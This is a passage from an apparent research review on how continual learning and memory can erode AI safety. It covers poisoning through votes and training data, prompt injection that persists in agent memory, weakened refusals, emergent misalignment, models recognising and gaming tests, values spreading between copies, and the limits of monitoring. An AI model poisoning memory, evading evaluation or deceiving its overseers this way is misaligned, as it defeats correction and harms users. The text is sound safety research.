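Hillel and colleagues also measured an upper limit by placing poisoned examples directly in the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the poisoning.

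In that test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned. Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. If this also holds for votes, a larger audience offers less protection than one might expect, and 200 poisoned votes could still have an effect among a million real ratings, where they would make up only 0.02%. A company could ignore repeated votes from one account, but an attacker might then open more accounts.

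Votes can help teach a model a false claim about an animal, even though each vote carries at most one bit of information and the claim takes many more. The claim comes from the attacker's request and reaches the training data inside the model's answer, which the vote only selects. The one-bit limit therefore applies only to what a rating adds, and training on rated conversations can teach more than that.

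Hillel and colleagues assume that the developer retrains from time to time, so a retrained copy is also vulnerable to this attack, although its developer has more time to notice the attack.

### Poisoned memory

An attacker who targets stored memory doesn't have to wait for training and may not even need to be a user. An agent that reads emails or web pages can come across text written to look like an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. If the agent copies this text into its notes, it will load the text again in later sessions. Keeping each user's memory separate limits how far the attack spreads, but it doesn't protect someone whose own assistant reads a malicious page.

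In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this on Hermes, an open-source framework for agents that update themselves. They tried 40 attacks, with aims such as stealing private data or disrupting the agent's work. All 40 persisted through the agent's own update process, and the framework's built-in security scanner blocked only one. This is strong evidence, but only about one framework. An attack that survives in memory also has no effect until the agent loads the planted note and acts on it.

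The paper also divides self-updating agents into 25 combinations of component and stage, and rates 17 of them as facing critical threats with no effective defence. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. They cover only agents that update without a person approving each change, so they don't apply to the Snowflake demonstration, in which an employee approved a rule before it affected other users' answers.

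### What persistence and sharing add

A malicious prompt affects a frozen model only while it remains in the context window, so the attacker has to start again when the session ends. If the system stores the prompt's effect, that effect persists after the attacker has gone, and the harm may first appear weeks later in a conversation about something else. The person who sees the bad answer has little reason to connect it with its source, such as an email the assistant read last month.

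A poisoned note affects more people when the memory holding it is shared. If one employee uses an assistant for 20 sessions a week and the assistant loads the note every time, the note affects about 1,000 sessions in a year. If the note is in a memory shared by 500 employees who use the assistant equally often, it affects 10,000 sessions in a week. If the same lesson enters the weights of a public model, it can reach anyone who asks a related question.

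Storing a piece of text can also give it more influence than it had at first. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, distinguishes permission to store something from permission to act on it. An assistant may reasonably remember that a manager once let a team skip a security review to meet a Friday deadline. If it later condenses its notes into the rule "skip the review on Fridays", it has turned a true and harmless record into a dangerous instruction. An attacker could exploit this, but it can also happen without one.

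Lin and colleagues warn that poisoning can reinforce itself. A poisoned memory might influence which examples the system later trains on, and that training might make it worse at recognising poison, letting more through. They cite experiments in which planted instructions became more entrenched as an agent kept updating. No one knows how common such loops are in real products, and many products never train on their own memories, a step this loop requires.

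Persistence gives defenders one advantage, because an investigator can find a note stored in plain text. Removing the note's effects is harder. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers can demonstrate an attack with one successful route, whereas a repair has to cover every place where the planted material might become active again. By the time someone deletes the original note, the assistant may have summarised it, copied it into a skill file or passed it to another agent. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing this derived material, or on testing whether the problem returns once the system starts learning again.

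## How ordinary use can change safeguards and goals

A system can also become less safe without anyone attacking it or approving of anything harmful. Suppose a coding assistant spends a month fixing bugs for customers who want nothing else. It gets better at fixing bugs, but it may also become more likely to write malware when asked. Researchers have measured such changes in laboratory agents, both those that retrain their weights and those that only keep notes.

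### Why harmless experience can weaken refusals

An agent that retrains its weights can lose a safeguard through catastrophic forgetting, just as it can lose a skill. Training on bug repairs gives the model no practice at declining requests, and, as Fazl Barez pointed out, its refusals depend on the same weights as its programming ability. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) suspect that refusals are especially easy to lose. They cite earlier research suggesting that safety training, which usually comes late in a model's development, has only a shallow effect.

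An agent with fixed weights can still change because of what it stores. Its notes record how it completed past tasks, and after a month of fixing bugs, it has had little reason to refuse anything. If a stranger then asks for malware, the software retrieves the most relevant notes and adds them to the model's context. Those notes all show the agent completing tasks, which may make it more likely to comply.

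Chen and colleagues describe the underlying mistake as treating an action's past success as permission to repeat it. An assistant may learn to free up space by deleting old files because this worked in a project where it could regenerate every file. The same lesson is dangerous in a folder that holds the only copies of someone's photographs. Chen and colleagues call this a possible cause of drift and don't claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

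### Four routes to misevolution

Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for an agent's efforts to improve itself that have unintended and undesirable results. They looked for it in agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows). The table gives the main results that have a baseline.

| What changed | How the agent learned | Test | Before | After |
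|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (7 billion) | Solved coding problems it had set itself | Refusals of 160 malware requests | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights (14 billion) | Same method | Same test | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Weights (7 billion, computer use) | Practised increasingly difficult tasks | Unsafe completions in 140 risky tasks | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | Took notes on 50 software problems | Refusals of 160 malware requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
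| Workflow | Searched for better steps over 20 rounds | Same test | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The first two models learned by a method called Absolute Zero, in which a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results, using no outside data. Shao and colleagues say that safety declined even when the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. They also tested two more general models trained in this way. On three broader sets of harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell for all four models, by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points. In a separate run of 200 training steps, safety declined gradually.

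Before self-training, the two coding models refused only about a third of malware requests. The results show that self-training can remove weak safeguards, but a model with thorough safety training might keep more of its safeguards.

The computer-use agent is a clearer example of how an agent can lose safeguards. Before training, it refused to insert a horrific image into an ordinary video to frighten viewers. After training, it opened the editing software and started work. Its rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving reCAPTCHA, a check that a visitor is human. The figures for single categories are unreliable because there were only 140 tasks across ten categories.

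The memory result is the most striking because the agent started with strong safeguards and its weights never changed. The agent, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on the software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from them. Assuming one answer per request, it then refused 87 of the 160 requests, down from 159. Successful attacks rose from 1 to 33, and the other 40 answers were neither. Shao and colleagues describe the drop in refusals as 45%. This is the drop in percentage points, and also about the relative drop, because the agent had refused almost everything at first. For the workflow agent, the paper reports a relative reduction of 84.6%, which is a drop of 30.7 percentage points.

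The memory experiment has a design weakness because it changed the agent's instructions as well as its memory. Before learning, the instructions described the agent only as a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, they also encouraged it to use strategies from past successes, and the notes made the prompt much longer. The notes, the encouragement or the extra length could each have weakened the refusals. When the researchers instead told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9%.

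Shao and colleagues also tested agents that handled sales, customer service, medical and financial questions. For each of 40 cases, they gave the agent a memory of six invented past experiences, three successes and three failures, that suggested a misleading shortcut. In one case, a medical agent whose memory favoured reassurance told someone who had been shot to take deep breaths. On average, the seven models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, compared with none when they had no memory. Because the researchers wrote the memories, the result doesn't show how often misleading ones would arise in ordinary use.

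In a simulation with live exchanges, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to favour refunds. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, and that one highly rated refund was apparently enough to cause the change. But the test at each stage had only ten questions, and the customers were language models. In the rating instructions printed in the paper's appendix, the simulated customer is told to give high scores only to a sales representative who lies about a drone. Those instructions don't fit the refund case well, but if they are typical, the simulated customers rewarded bad conduct far more consistently than real ones would.

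The evidence on tools is weaker. An agent was first given a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, for which it could write and save a tool. It was then given a similar task with a trap, such as an archive designed to write files outside the chosen folder. Across 25 pairs of tasks and eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. The test didn't include agents that wrote new code each time, so it isn't clear whether saving tools made agents less safe.

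Agents were also poor at noticing malicious code hidden in software from the internet. The best model refused to turn such software into a tool in only 7.28% of 371 cases. However, the agents had instructions to rely mainly on each project's description and not its code. When the researchers asked the same model to consider safety, it refused in 69.0% of cases.

The workflow result comes partly from how the answers were selected. The improved workflow made three separate attempts at each request and then selected one, and Shao and colleagues found that it tended to select the more detailed answer. A refusal is seldom the most detailed. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the agent refused only when all three attempts were refusals, it would refuse 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of the time. The measured rate was 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, since a model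 that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. Still, a selection step that looks like ordinary quality control can discard refusals without any change to the model.

### Harmless tasks and the bias towards acting

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied memory more systematically, using seven models without changing their weights. The web agents learned from harmless tasks such as using shops and forums, and the household agents learned from 269 harmless chores in a simulated home. The researchers then measured how often the agents complied with harmful requests. In one system the agents collected all their experience beforehand, and in the other they kept adding to it. For each new request, the software retrieved the three most relevant items from memory.

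When the agents had collected their experience beforehand, compliance rose for every model on all three tests. The increases ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points on a test of 100 harmful browser tasks, from 1.8 to 6.7 on a web test with 657 cases, and from 3.3 to 11.9 in the simulated home. The paper's main table also gives relative increases, which look bigger. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, went from 37% to 50% on the browser test, an increase of 13 points or 35.1%.

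Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a longer prompt alone could cause the change, which Shao and colleagues had not done in their memory experiment. They removed the stored experience and padded the instructions to the same length. The table shows how often agents that kept adding to their memory complied with harmful requests on the browser test.

| Model | No experience | Stored experience | Padded instructions |
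|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Padding had little effect, so the content of the experience must account for most of the increase. Retrieving more items also made agents less safe, even though each item was harmless.

To find out why, annotators read the cases where stored experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Some experiences contained actions that are fine in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something. Others contained a general routine, such as opening a container and putting an object in it. In a third group, the agent had previously failed only because its output was badly formatted, and the experience fixed the formatting. This group made up at most 17.4% of cases in the browser test but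 up to 38.9% in the household test. In these cases the agent became more capable, not more willing to comply, so the rise in harmful compliance somewhat overstates the loss of safeguards, especially in the household test.

Most of the increase in compliance came early, and no model returned to its original level. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from about 52% to just over 55%. This is a small change for one model on 657 cases, and chance could account for much of it. Zhao and colleagues take it as evidence that the decline in safety keeps getting worse, but it fits a modest, lasting decline better than a steady rise towards complete compliance.

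An agent in real use would also meet harmful requests and could learn from refusing them, so the researchers added experience from 50 harmful tasks. When the agent's memories showed it only carrying out these tasks, it became even less safe. When they included refusals, harmful compliance rose much less, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks because it had started refusing some of them. A company that corrects for excessive compliance could introduce excessive refusal, or the reverse, and customers would complain much sooner about an assistant that refuses ordinary work than about one that complies with harmful requests.

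### How closely these agents resemble products

The models in these experiments include commercial ones, and the memory systems resemble the project notes and skill files that coding agents use. A company that lets its assistant distill lessons from completed tasks should therefore expect some pressure towards acting. But the agents had simple instructions and stored their lessons automatically, whereas in some products users can edit memories or an employee approves new rules. As Pacchiardi and colleagues note, developers also commonly use separate software to monitor a deployed model's inputs and outputs. Such monitors might block malware that the agent had agreed to write.

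The weight experiments are further from current practice. Their training data had no examples of refusing, though a developer could easily add some. In one of the general models, the share of safe answers fell from 64.0% to 59.5%. Shao and colleagues then gave it a short round of safety training, which raised the share to 62.75%.

If a company changes the weights only between versions, it can test each new version with 160 malware requests before any customer uses it, and that test would reveal a drop as large as the one in the coding models. Notes are harder to check because every customer's assistant builds up a different set.

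### Emergent misalignment

Forgetting can explain why a model refuses less, but some training also makes a model behave badly in ways nobody taught it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues reported that training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code led to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extends the finding to training on wrong answers in other fields, to reinforcement learning on models that reason before answering, and to models that never had safety training. Forgetting can't fully explain the behaviour of models that had no safety training to forget.

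The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text. Training on insecure code could teach it a narrow habit, or it could strengthen a character who would write such code on purpose and would also give harmful advice about money or health. Researchers look for such characters among the model's features, which are patterns in its internal activity associated with an idea or manner. They can strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs, a technique called steering. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies a "toxic persona" feature that has an especially strong effect.

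*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models. Harmful training strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

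One objection is that a feature found in a misaligned model might be a result of the change and not its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the relevant patterns before any harmful training, then comparing their effects with those of random patterns. This makes it more likely that harmful training draws on something already in the model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) instead suggests that the model gets worse at keeping its characters distinct. The paper proposes testing this by training a model on harmful examples while forcing it to keep its other characters distinct. If the assistant still becomes misaligned, the model can switch characters without this collapse.

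Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a misaligned model does much worse on some questions than on others. A company that tests a model on only a few questions could therefore miss the problem. The original model's internal activity on a question partly predicted how badly the trained model would answer it.

Ordinary use could teach a system the wrong thing without anyone intending it. The programmer who accepted an upload page that exposed customers' files approved insecure code, and a system that learns from accepted edits would learn from that one. But most accepted code is sound, whereas the experiments used examples chosen for being bad. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports that a small amount of good data, even on an unrelated subject, can reverse the change. An assistant that does a normal mix of work may therefore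 get enough good examples to protect it. The risk seems greater for an assistant that works mostly for a business with bad incentives, although these studies don't show that normal use of a product causes emergent misalignment.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

Rewarding a model for one style of speaking can affect how it speaks in others, as one harmless case shows. ChatGPT used to let users choose a "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published in April 2026, explains that the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins more often with GPT-5.1. While training the Nerdy personality, the company had unknowingly given especially high rewards to creature metaphors.

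According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of goblins rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of those mentions, so Nerdy answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers. The other third appeared in answers where nobody had asked for that style. The habit spread through a loop in training. Playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, received high rewards. The model then mentioned goblins more often, and OpenAI used some of its answers as examples for further training.

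OpenAI turned off the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward. Even so, Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, twice told the model not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

Pacchiardi and colleagues use the goblins and emergent misalignment as examples of one change in behaviour causing another that seems unrelated. Both came from training by developers, and the faulty reward was OpenAI's own, so neither shows a deployed system learning from its users. The goblins also show the limits of testing between versions, because the habit grew over several generations before OpenAI traced it. OpenAI says the habit developed without the sudden fall in a test score that usually points to a bug. A slight increase in misleading reassurance would be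 much harder to find than the goblins, which are easy to count once someone notices them.

### Could the goals themselves change?

A goal is what a system tries to bring about across many situations, so an agent can start refusing less often, or talking about goblins, without having new goals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the LessWrong sequence, suggests three plausible ways that goals might change through use. It doesn't report a deployed system whose goals changed in these ways, though parts of each have precedents.

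In the first case, a system acquires new goals from tasks the developer didn't choose. This can happen only if the system does much of its learning after release, its work rewards undesirable traits, and those traits spread beyond the job. Most products today don't meet the first condition, because their weights stay fixed. The second is easy to imagine, and the post gives a research example in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. Emergent misalignment makes the third more believable. The post adds that jobs lasting weeks may favour systems that plan towards distant results. But many jobs reward honesty and care, and limiting how far the system can move from its tested version would also limit how much its goals could change.

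In the second case, a system reflects on its values, reorganises them and stores the conclusion. The post takes this idea from Richard Ngo, who calls it value systematization. An agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Ngo's main example is someone who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about maximising welfare. Such a change can lead someone to care about animals but, taken to an extreme, could also lead them to favour killing everyone to end suffering.

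Suppose an assistant is meant to be helpful and honest, and a customer asks it to write an upbeat report about a failing project. The assistant might decide that honesty matters only because it usually helps people, and save that as a rule. It would then have a reason to deceive people whenever it thought deception would help them. Without lasting memory, it would lose this conclusion at the end of the session.

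The post argues that AI systems will reflect on their goals, but acknowledges that several researchers disagree. An agent can think about how to finish a report without asking whether finishing reports is worthwhile, and developers might build agents that don't question their instructions. The post replies that choosing a method often means asking whether an intermediate goal is worth pursuing, so a capable agent will already be in the habit of evaluating goals. The agent could then start to evaluate its main values too when its goals conflict or when it is unclear what humans want.

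Developers may also encourage such reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the model's intended values, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine those values and find that it endorses them.

A new belief about the world could also change a system's values. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, and argued from this that it is incoherent to care greatly about one's own future welfare but not at all about other people's. The post describes a hypothetical model that values conscious welfare and later decides that consciousness doesn't exist. It might carry on as before, attach the value to something else or conclude that nothing matters. All of this is speculation, and some of these changes could be improvements.

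The third route is the spread of values from one copy of an AI system to another. An indirect form already exists. The post cites Adele Lopez's account of "spiral personas", characters that appear in some chatbot conversations and encourage users to bring them back in new chats, share the prompts that produce them and post descriptions of them online. These personas depend on people to spread them, but copies that share a memory or weight updates could influence one another directly.

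Alex Mallen, whom the post cites, argues that this would favour some values over others. A copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to leave notes that make later copies want it too, while a copy that only wants to finish today's spreadsheet does not. Such values could become common in a shared memory even if they were rare at first, and Mallen believes most of them are dangerous. For this to happen, at least one copy would have to acquire such a value, write it down and persuade the others to adopt it. Nobody has shown all of this happening in a product, and a memory limited to facts about a company's software would leave little room for it.

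The three routes could also combine. An agent might pick up a bad habit at work, turn it into a general principle by reflecting on it, and pass the principle on through shared notes. A commenter on the post suggested that a system could also take control of its own reward. A co-author agreed that this deserved a mention and thought learning in use would make it more likely, but pointed out that a system can learn continually without access to its reward.

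### Whether good character and readable memory would help

The post expresses cautious optimism that character training, which teaches a model values and a stable personality, will become hard to override even with a lot of later training. If so, an assistant could work for a dishonest business without becoming dishonest, and could reflect on its values without abandoning them. It is encouraging that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, but less encouraging that safety training only partly restored the damaged model in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. Neither experiment tested whether a strong character can withstand years of varied work.

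Readable memory would help most with reflection and with spread between copies. If an agent must write its conclusions in ordinary language, another model can look for entries such as "honesty matters only when it helps" and flag them before other copies load them. That model can also see what the agent has learned, not just what it is currently doing. The post cites Ben Rank and Maksym Andriushchenko, who expect researchers to study how to monitor memories and whether they are faithful. Faithfulness matters because an agent might act on something it never wrote down.

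Reading entries one at a time would not have prevented the decline that Zhao and colleagues measured, because every entry was harmless. An overseer would have to look at the whole collection and notice, for example, that it contained 300 completed tasks and no refusals.

Lasting memory could also make an agent easier to question. According to the post, OpenAI's reasoning models lose their earlier reasoning from the context window after they answer, so a model asked to confess to bad behaviour may no longer have the relevant information. A lasting record would preserve it. The reader who raised the possibility of a system controlling its own reward also suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than its answers do, because it is harder to fake. That may be true while the agent has no reason to think anyone reads its notes, but an agent trained to keep acceptable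 notes could learn to leave things out.

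## Whether anyone can predict or test what it will learn next

A company would worry less about such changes if it could predict them, or detect each one soon after it happened. It also needs to know how fast its test results go out of date.

### How test results expire

In his essay for Oxford AIGI, Fazl Barez imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that tests well before release. It refuses to write malware, offers only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default. He then describes three ways months of use could make those results wrong.

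- CodeBot might become more capable. Security researchers discuss flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it learns how to exploit them.
- Its refusals might weaken. When CodeBot declines a request, some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If it learns from what satisfies people, it will learn that those who push back usually have a good reason. It will then give in sooner to everyone.
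- It might learn to recognise tests. Testers tend to write formally and probe one subject systematically. If CodeBot is more careful in such conversations than in ordinary ones, a test measures only how it behaves during tests.

Repeating the tests would reveal new hacking skills or weaker refusals, but not that CodeBot had learned to recognise tests. In that case, CodeBot would pass again and the company would become more confident for no good reason. Barez offers all three as scenarios, and laboratory experiments have so far given the most support to the loss of refusals.

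In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk from early 2026, Chan describes a kind of test that might help with the problem of recognition. Testers change a request in a way that shouldn't matter and check that the answer stays the same. Her example is a self-driving car, which should obey traffic laws the same way by day and night, whatever the laws are that year. A company could ask CodeBot for the same malware once in an examiner's language and once in a hurried programmer's. Chan notes that nobody has applied such methods to continual learning yet, and she doubts they would be enough.

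She also warns that a model may adapt to any test that a company runs continually. Even with learning switched off in the tested copy, the company uses the results to choose which versions to release. Suppose a faulty version has a 5% chance of passing, and engineers respond to each failure with a small adjustment that leaves the fault in place. The chance that at least one of the first 14 attempts passes is then better than even.

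The timing of a test matters too. Chen and colleagues point out that a stored note can have no effect until a later task activates it. For example, an assistant that has wrongly concluded it should skip security reviews on Fridays will pass a test on Tuesday.

Tests can also make an agent look less safe than it is. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary conversation earlier in a session made agents safer, even when it had nothing to do with safety. The benchmarks it discusses test each request at the start of a session, when the agents were least safe.

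### A decline that passes every check

Suppose an assistant refuses 99% of harmful requests in company tests, and each update lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points. If the company updates it every five hours, Cursor's fastest pace, and blocks only versions whose refusal rate is at least one percentage point lower than the previous version's, it will never block an update.

| Updates | Time since release | Refusal rate | Drop from previous version | Drop from original version |
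|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 98.9% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 11 | 55 hours | 97.9% | 0.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 72 | 15 days | 91.8% | 0.1 points | 7.2 points |
| 144 | 30 days | 84.6% | 0.1 points | 14.4 points |

After 30 days, the assistant has passed 144 checks but complies with 15.4% of harmful requests, up from 1%. Comparing each version with the original would catch the increase after about two days and require a smaller test. With 1,000 harmful requests per version, chance often shifts the measured difference by half a point, so the alarm might come a few updates early or late. To distinguish a 0.1-point change from chance, the company would need about 80,000 requests per version.

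A real decline is unlikely to be this regular. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, most of the decline came early, and comparing the system with its previous version might have revealed that early drop.

*RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language-model systems safely, recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. It measures drift as the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose different kinds of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. For the harmful requests in the example, drift would be about 0.1% at every update, which looks harmless. Adding up these values gives an upper limit on the total change, so 144 such updates can change the outcome of at most 14.4% of requests. The measure misses changes in the content of answers, so *RADE* pairs it with separate checks of correctness.

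At 1,000 test answers per update, a shared model updated 144 times a month needs 144,000 answers a month, which a large company can afford. Testing a separate copy for each user would cost far more. If a million users each had an assistant that updated daily, and each sent it 20 requests a day, running the same 1,000-answer test on every update would take 50 times as many answers as serving the users.

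A test of 20 requests per copy would only double the work. It would catch about 96% of copies that had fallen to 84.6%, but about 18% of healthy copies would also fail at least one request by chance, causing about 180,000 false alarms a day. The company could instead test a random sample of 1,000 copies, which would estimate the average well. But if one copy in 10,000 had gone badly wrong, the sample would have less than a 10% chance of including one.

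Chan suggests that the difficulty depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which comes to 720,000 new versions a day.

### Studying the path a system takes

Testing every version of every copy is impractical, so Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying how a system's behaviour changes as it learns. A system's internal state is everything it carries forward, such as notes and weights. They summarise this state as a behavioural profile, a set of capabilities and propensities such as skill at planning and a tendency to refuse. The profile changes as the update rule changes the state, and they call the path it follows the trajectory.

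Pacchiardi and colleagues compare the profile to the personality traits that psychologists use, since nobody could describe a person by listing all their experiences. Two assistants with completely different notes can have the same profile. The path a system takes as it learns is hard to predict, partly because users respond to the system, which then learns from their replies.

Evaluators would need to work out what a system could become, including how likely typical use is to make it unsafe and how easily an attacker could do so. They would also need to forecast how a particular copy will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the first task more important for addressing harm from ordinary use. They consider forecasting more important against attackers, because it may reveal that a series of innocent-looking requests is leading to something dangerous.

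To map what a system might learn, evaluators would build test environments where many copies of it learn over many sessions. They could write the inputs themselves, have simulated users react to each answer, or let the system choose its own next step. At regular intervals they would switch off learning, test each copy and switch learning on again. A coding assistant, for example, might work through six simulated months with a test after each week. The results would depend on how closely the simulated users resembled real ones, and on whether the assistant behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

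The records would then be used to train a monitor, a second model that makes the forecasts. One training example might contain the assistant's state in week 10, its work in weeks 11 to 14 and its test results in week 14. The monitor's probabilities should also be accurate, so that among 100 copies given a 10% risk of becoming unsafe, about 10 become unsafe. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one working example, by Bigelow and colleagues, which predicts how a model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates within a single conversation.

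### Two ways a forecast could fail

A monitor can learn from examples only if similar copies with similar experiences end up similar. In some systems they don't. Weather forecasters understand the equations that govern the atmosphere, but tiny differences in today's conditions grow until a long-range forecast is useless. If *d*₀ is the initial difference between two copies and λ its growth rate, the difference after *n* updates is roughly

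*d*ₙ = *d*₀ × e^(λ*n*).

If two copies of an assistant differ by 0.01 percentage points in how often they refuse, and the difference doubles with each update, they will differ by about 10 points after ten updates. Measuring the starting point ten times as precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only three or four updates, which is less than a day at Cursor's update rate.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, which mathematicians call attractors. Suppose an assistant handles a borderline request by picking three past cases at random and doing what it did in most of them. If it refused in a share *p* of its stored cases, the chance that it refuses the new request is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If each round of new cases then replaces the old ones, an assistant that starts with 60% refusals reaches 99.8% after six rounds, while one that starts with 40% falls to 0.2%.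 Testers who started every copy at 60% would never see the bad outcome, in which the assistant almost stops refusing.

Each problem can occur without the other. The assistant with three past cases is easy to forecast unless it starts near 50%, and a system can be highly sensitive while always staying within the same range of behaviour.

According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, it is much easier to find either problem than to rule it out. One pair of copies that drift apart, or one copy that settles into a new state, shows that the problem exists, but proving its absence requires knowing about every state the system could reach. Because language models choose their words partly at random, testers would need repeated runs to tell sensitivity from ordinary variation. Even so, ruling out a problem would still be harder than finding one. If 300 simulated copies all turn out well, the true failure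 rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a million users, each with their own copy, that would be 10,000 bad copies, even if the simulation matched real use perfectly.

Sensitivity is less of a problem for forecasts about a whole population. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Similarly, a company might predict that 2% of a system's copies will become unsafe without knowing which ones. That forecast would help the company decide whether to release the system, but not which users to protect.

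Both obstacles are plausible for AI systems, but Pacchiardi and colleagues treat their severity as a question for experiments. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the fourth post in the LessWrong sequence, also leaves open whether developers can work around them. Nobody appears to have since measured either obstacle in a deployed system.

### What recent experiments have measured

Researchers have begun to test agents as they learn. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that kept notes or skill files while trading in simulated markets. The model's weights stayed fixed, but each agent had five opportunities to update its files. After each one, the researchers froze a copy of the agent and tested it on tasks it had not learned from.

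One study compared nine learning methods with an agent that never learned. The most successful, SkillBoost, gained 1.60 points on new tasks similar to its practice, but only 0.54 when the market information or the rival traders changed. In another test, agents learned one kind of task and then three unrelated ones. Scores varied even for the agent that never learned, and only SkillOpt showed more forgetting than that agent. SkillOpt's extra loss averaged 0.53 points, and the worst tenth of runs accounted for 0.52 of that. If refusals decline in the same uneven way, testing a handful of copies could easily miss those whose refusals declined most.

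The researchers also changed a rule that the agents had already learned. After one lesson on the new rule, four of the nine methods did worse than the agent that never learned, but after two lessons those four did better than it. Anyone who extrapolated from the first lesson would have predicted the wrong direction, though some of the differences are small enough to be chance. These results concern trading skill, and at Cursor's pace five updates take only about a day.

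*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) covers longer periods, tracking how well agents handle the same knowledge over 50 to 200 sessions. The closest test of sensitivity is in *The Past Is Prologue* (2026), which gave a small model with a memory the same tasks in five different orders and compared its final accuracy on programming problems. Such a comparison can show that order matters, but researchers would also have to measure the copies along the way to show that small differences grow exponentially.

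Forecasts of safety itself have so far covered single rounds of training. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a system that reads a training set and estimates whether it will make a model worse in a specified way, such as more deceptive or more flattering. It combines four signals:

- how often that fault appeared in earlier training runs;
- how consistently the data push towards it;
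- how broadly the data push towards bad behaviour;
- how often the model already shows the fault.

They tested it on 426 cases involving unfamiliar data and models stronger than those it had learned from. Given one case where the fault appeared and one where it didn't, the system ranked the two correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading AI models that only read a sample of the data scored between 48% and 65%, and models forecasting their own behaviour did slightly worse than chance.

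This is real progress, but far from enough to screen a stream of updates. When half the cases were harmful, the system classified about 70% correctly. Suppose it is equally accurate on harmful and harmless updates, and 10 updates in 1,000 are harmful. It would catch 7 and miss 3, and it would wrongly flag 297 harmless updates. The experiments also used only 1,000 training examples at a time and measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions. In a self-learning system, an error in one forecast would carry over into the next.

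*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports a similar result for feedback gaming. Researchers predicted gaming at later checkpoints with a ranking accuracy of 82%, using signs such as how varied a model's answers were during training.

### Whether companies need such forecasts

A company might reasonably prefer to filter what the system produces, because a filter that detects malware works however the assistant came to write it. Chan lists such filters among the methods that might still work, and notes that some that read the model's internal activity need little compute and perform about as well as a separate language model.

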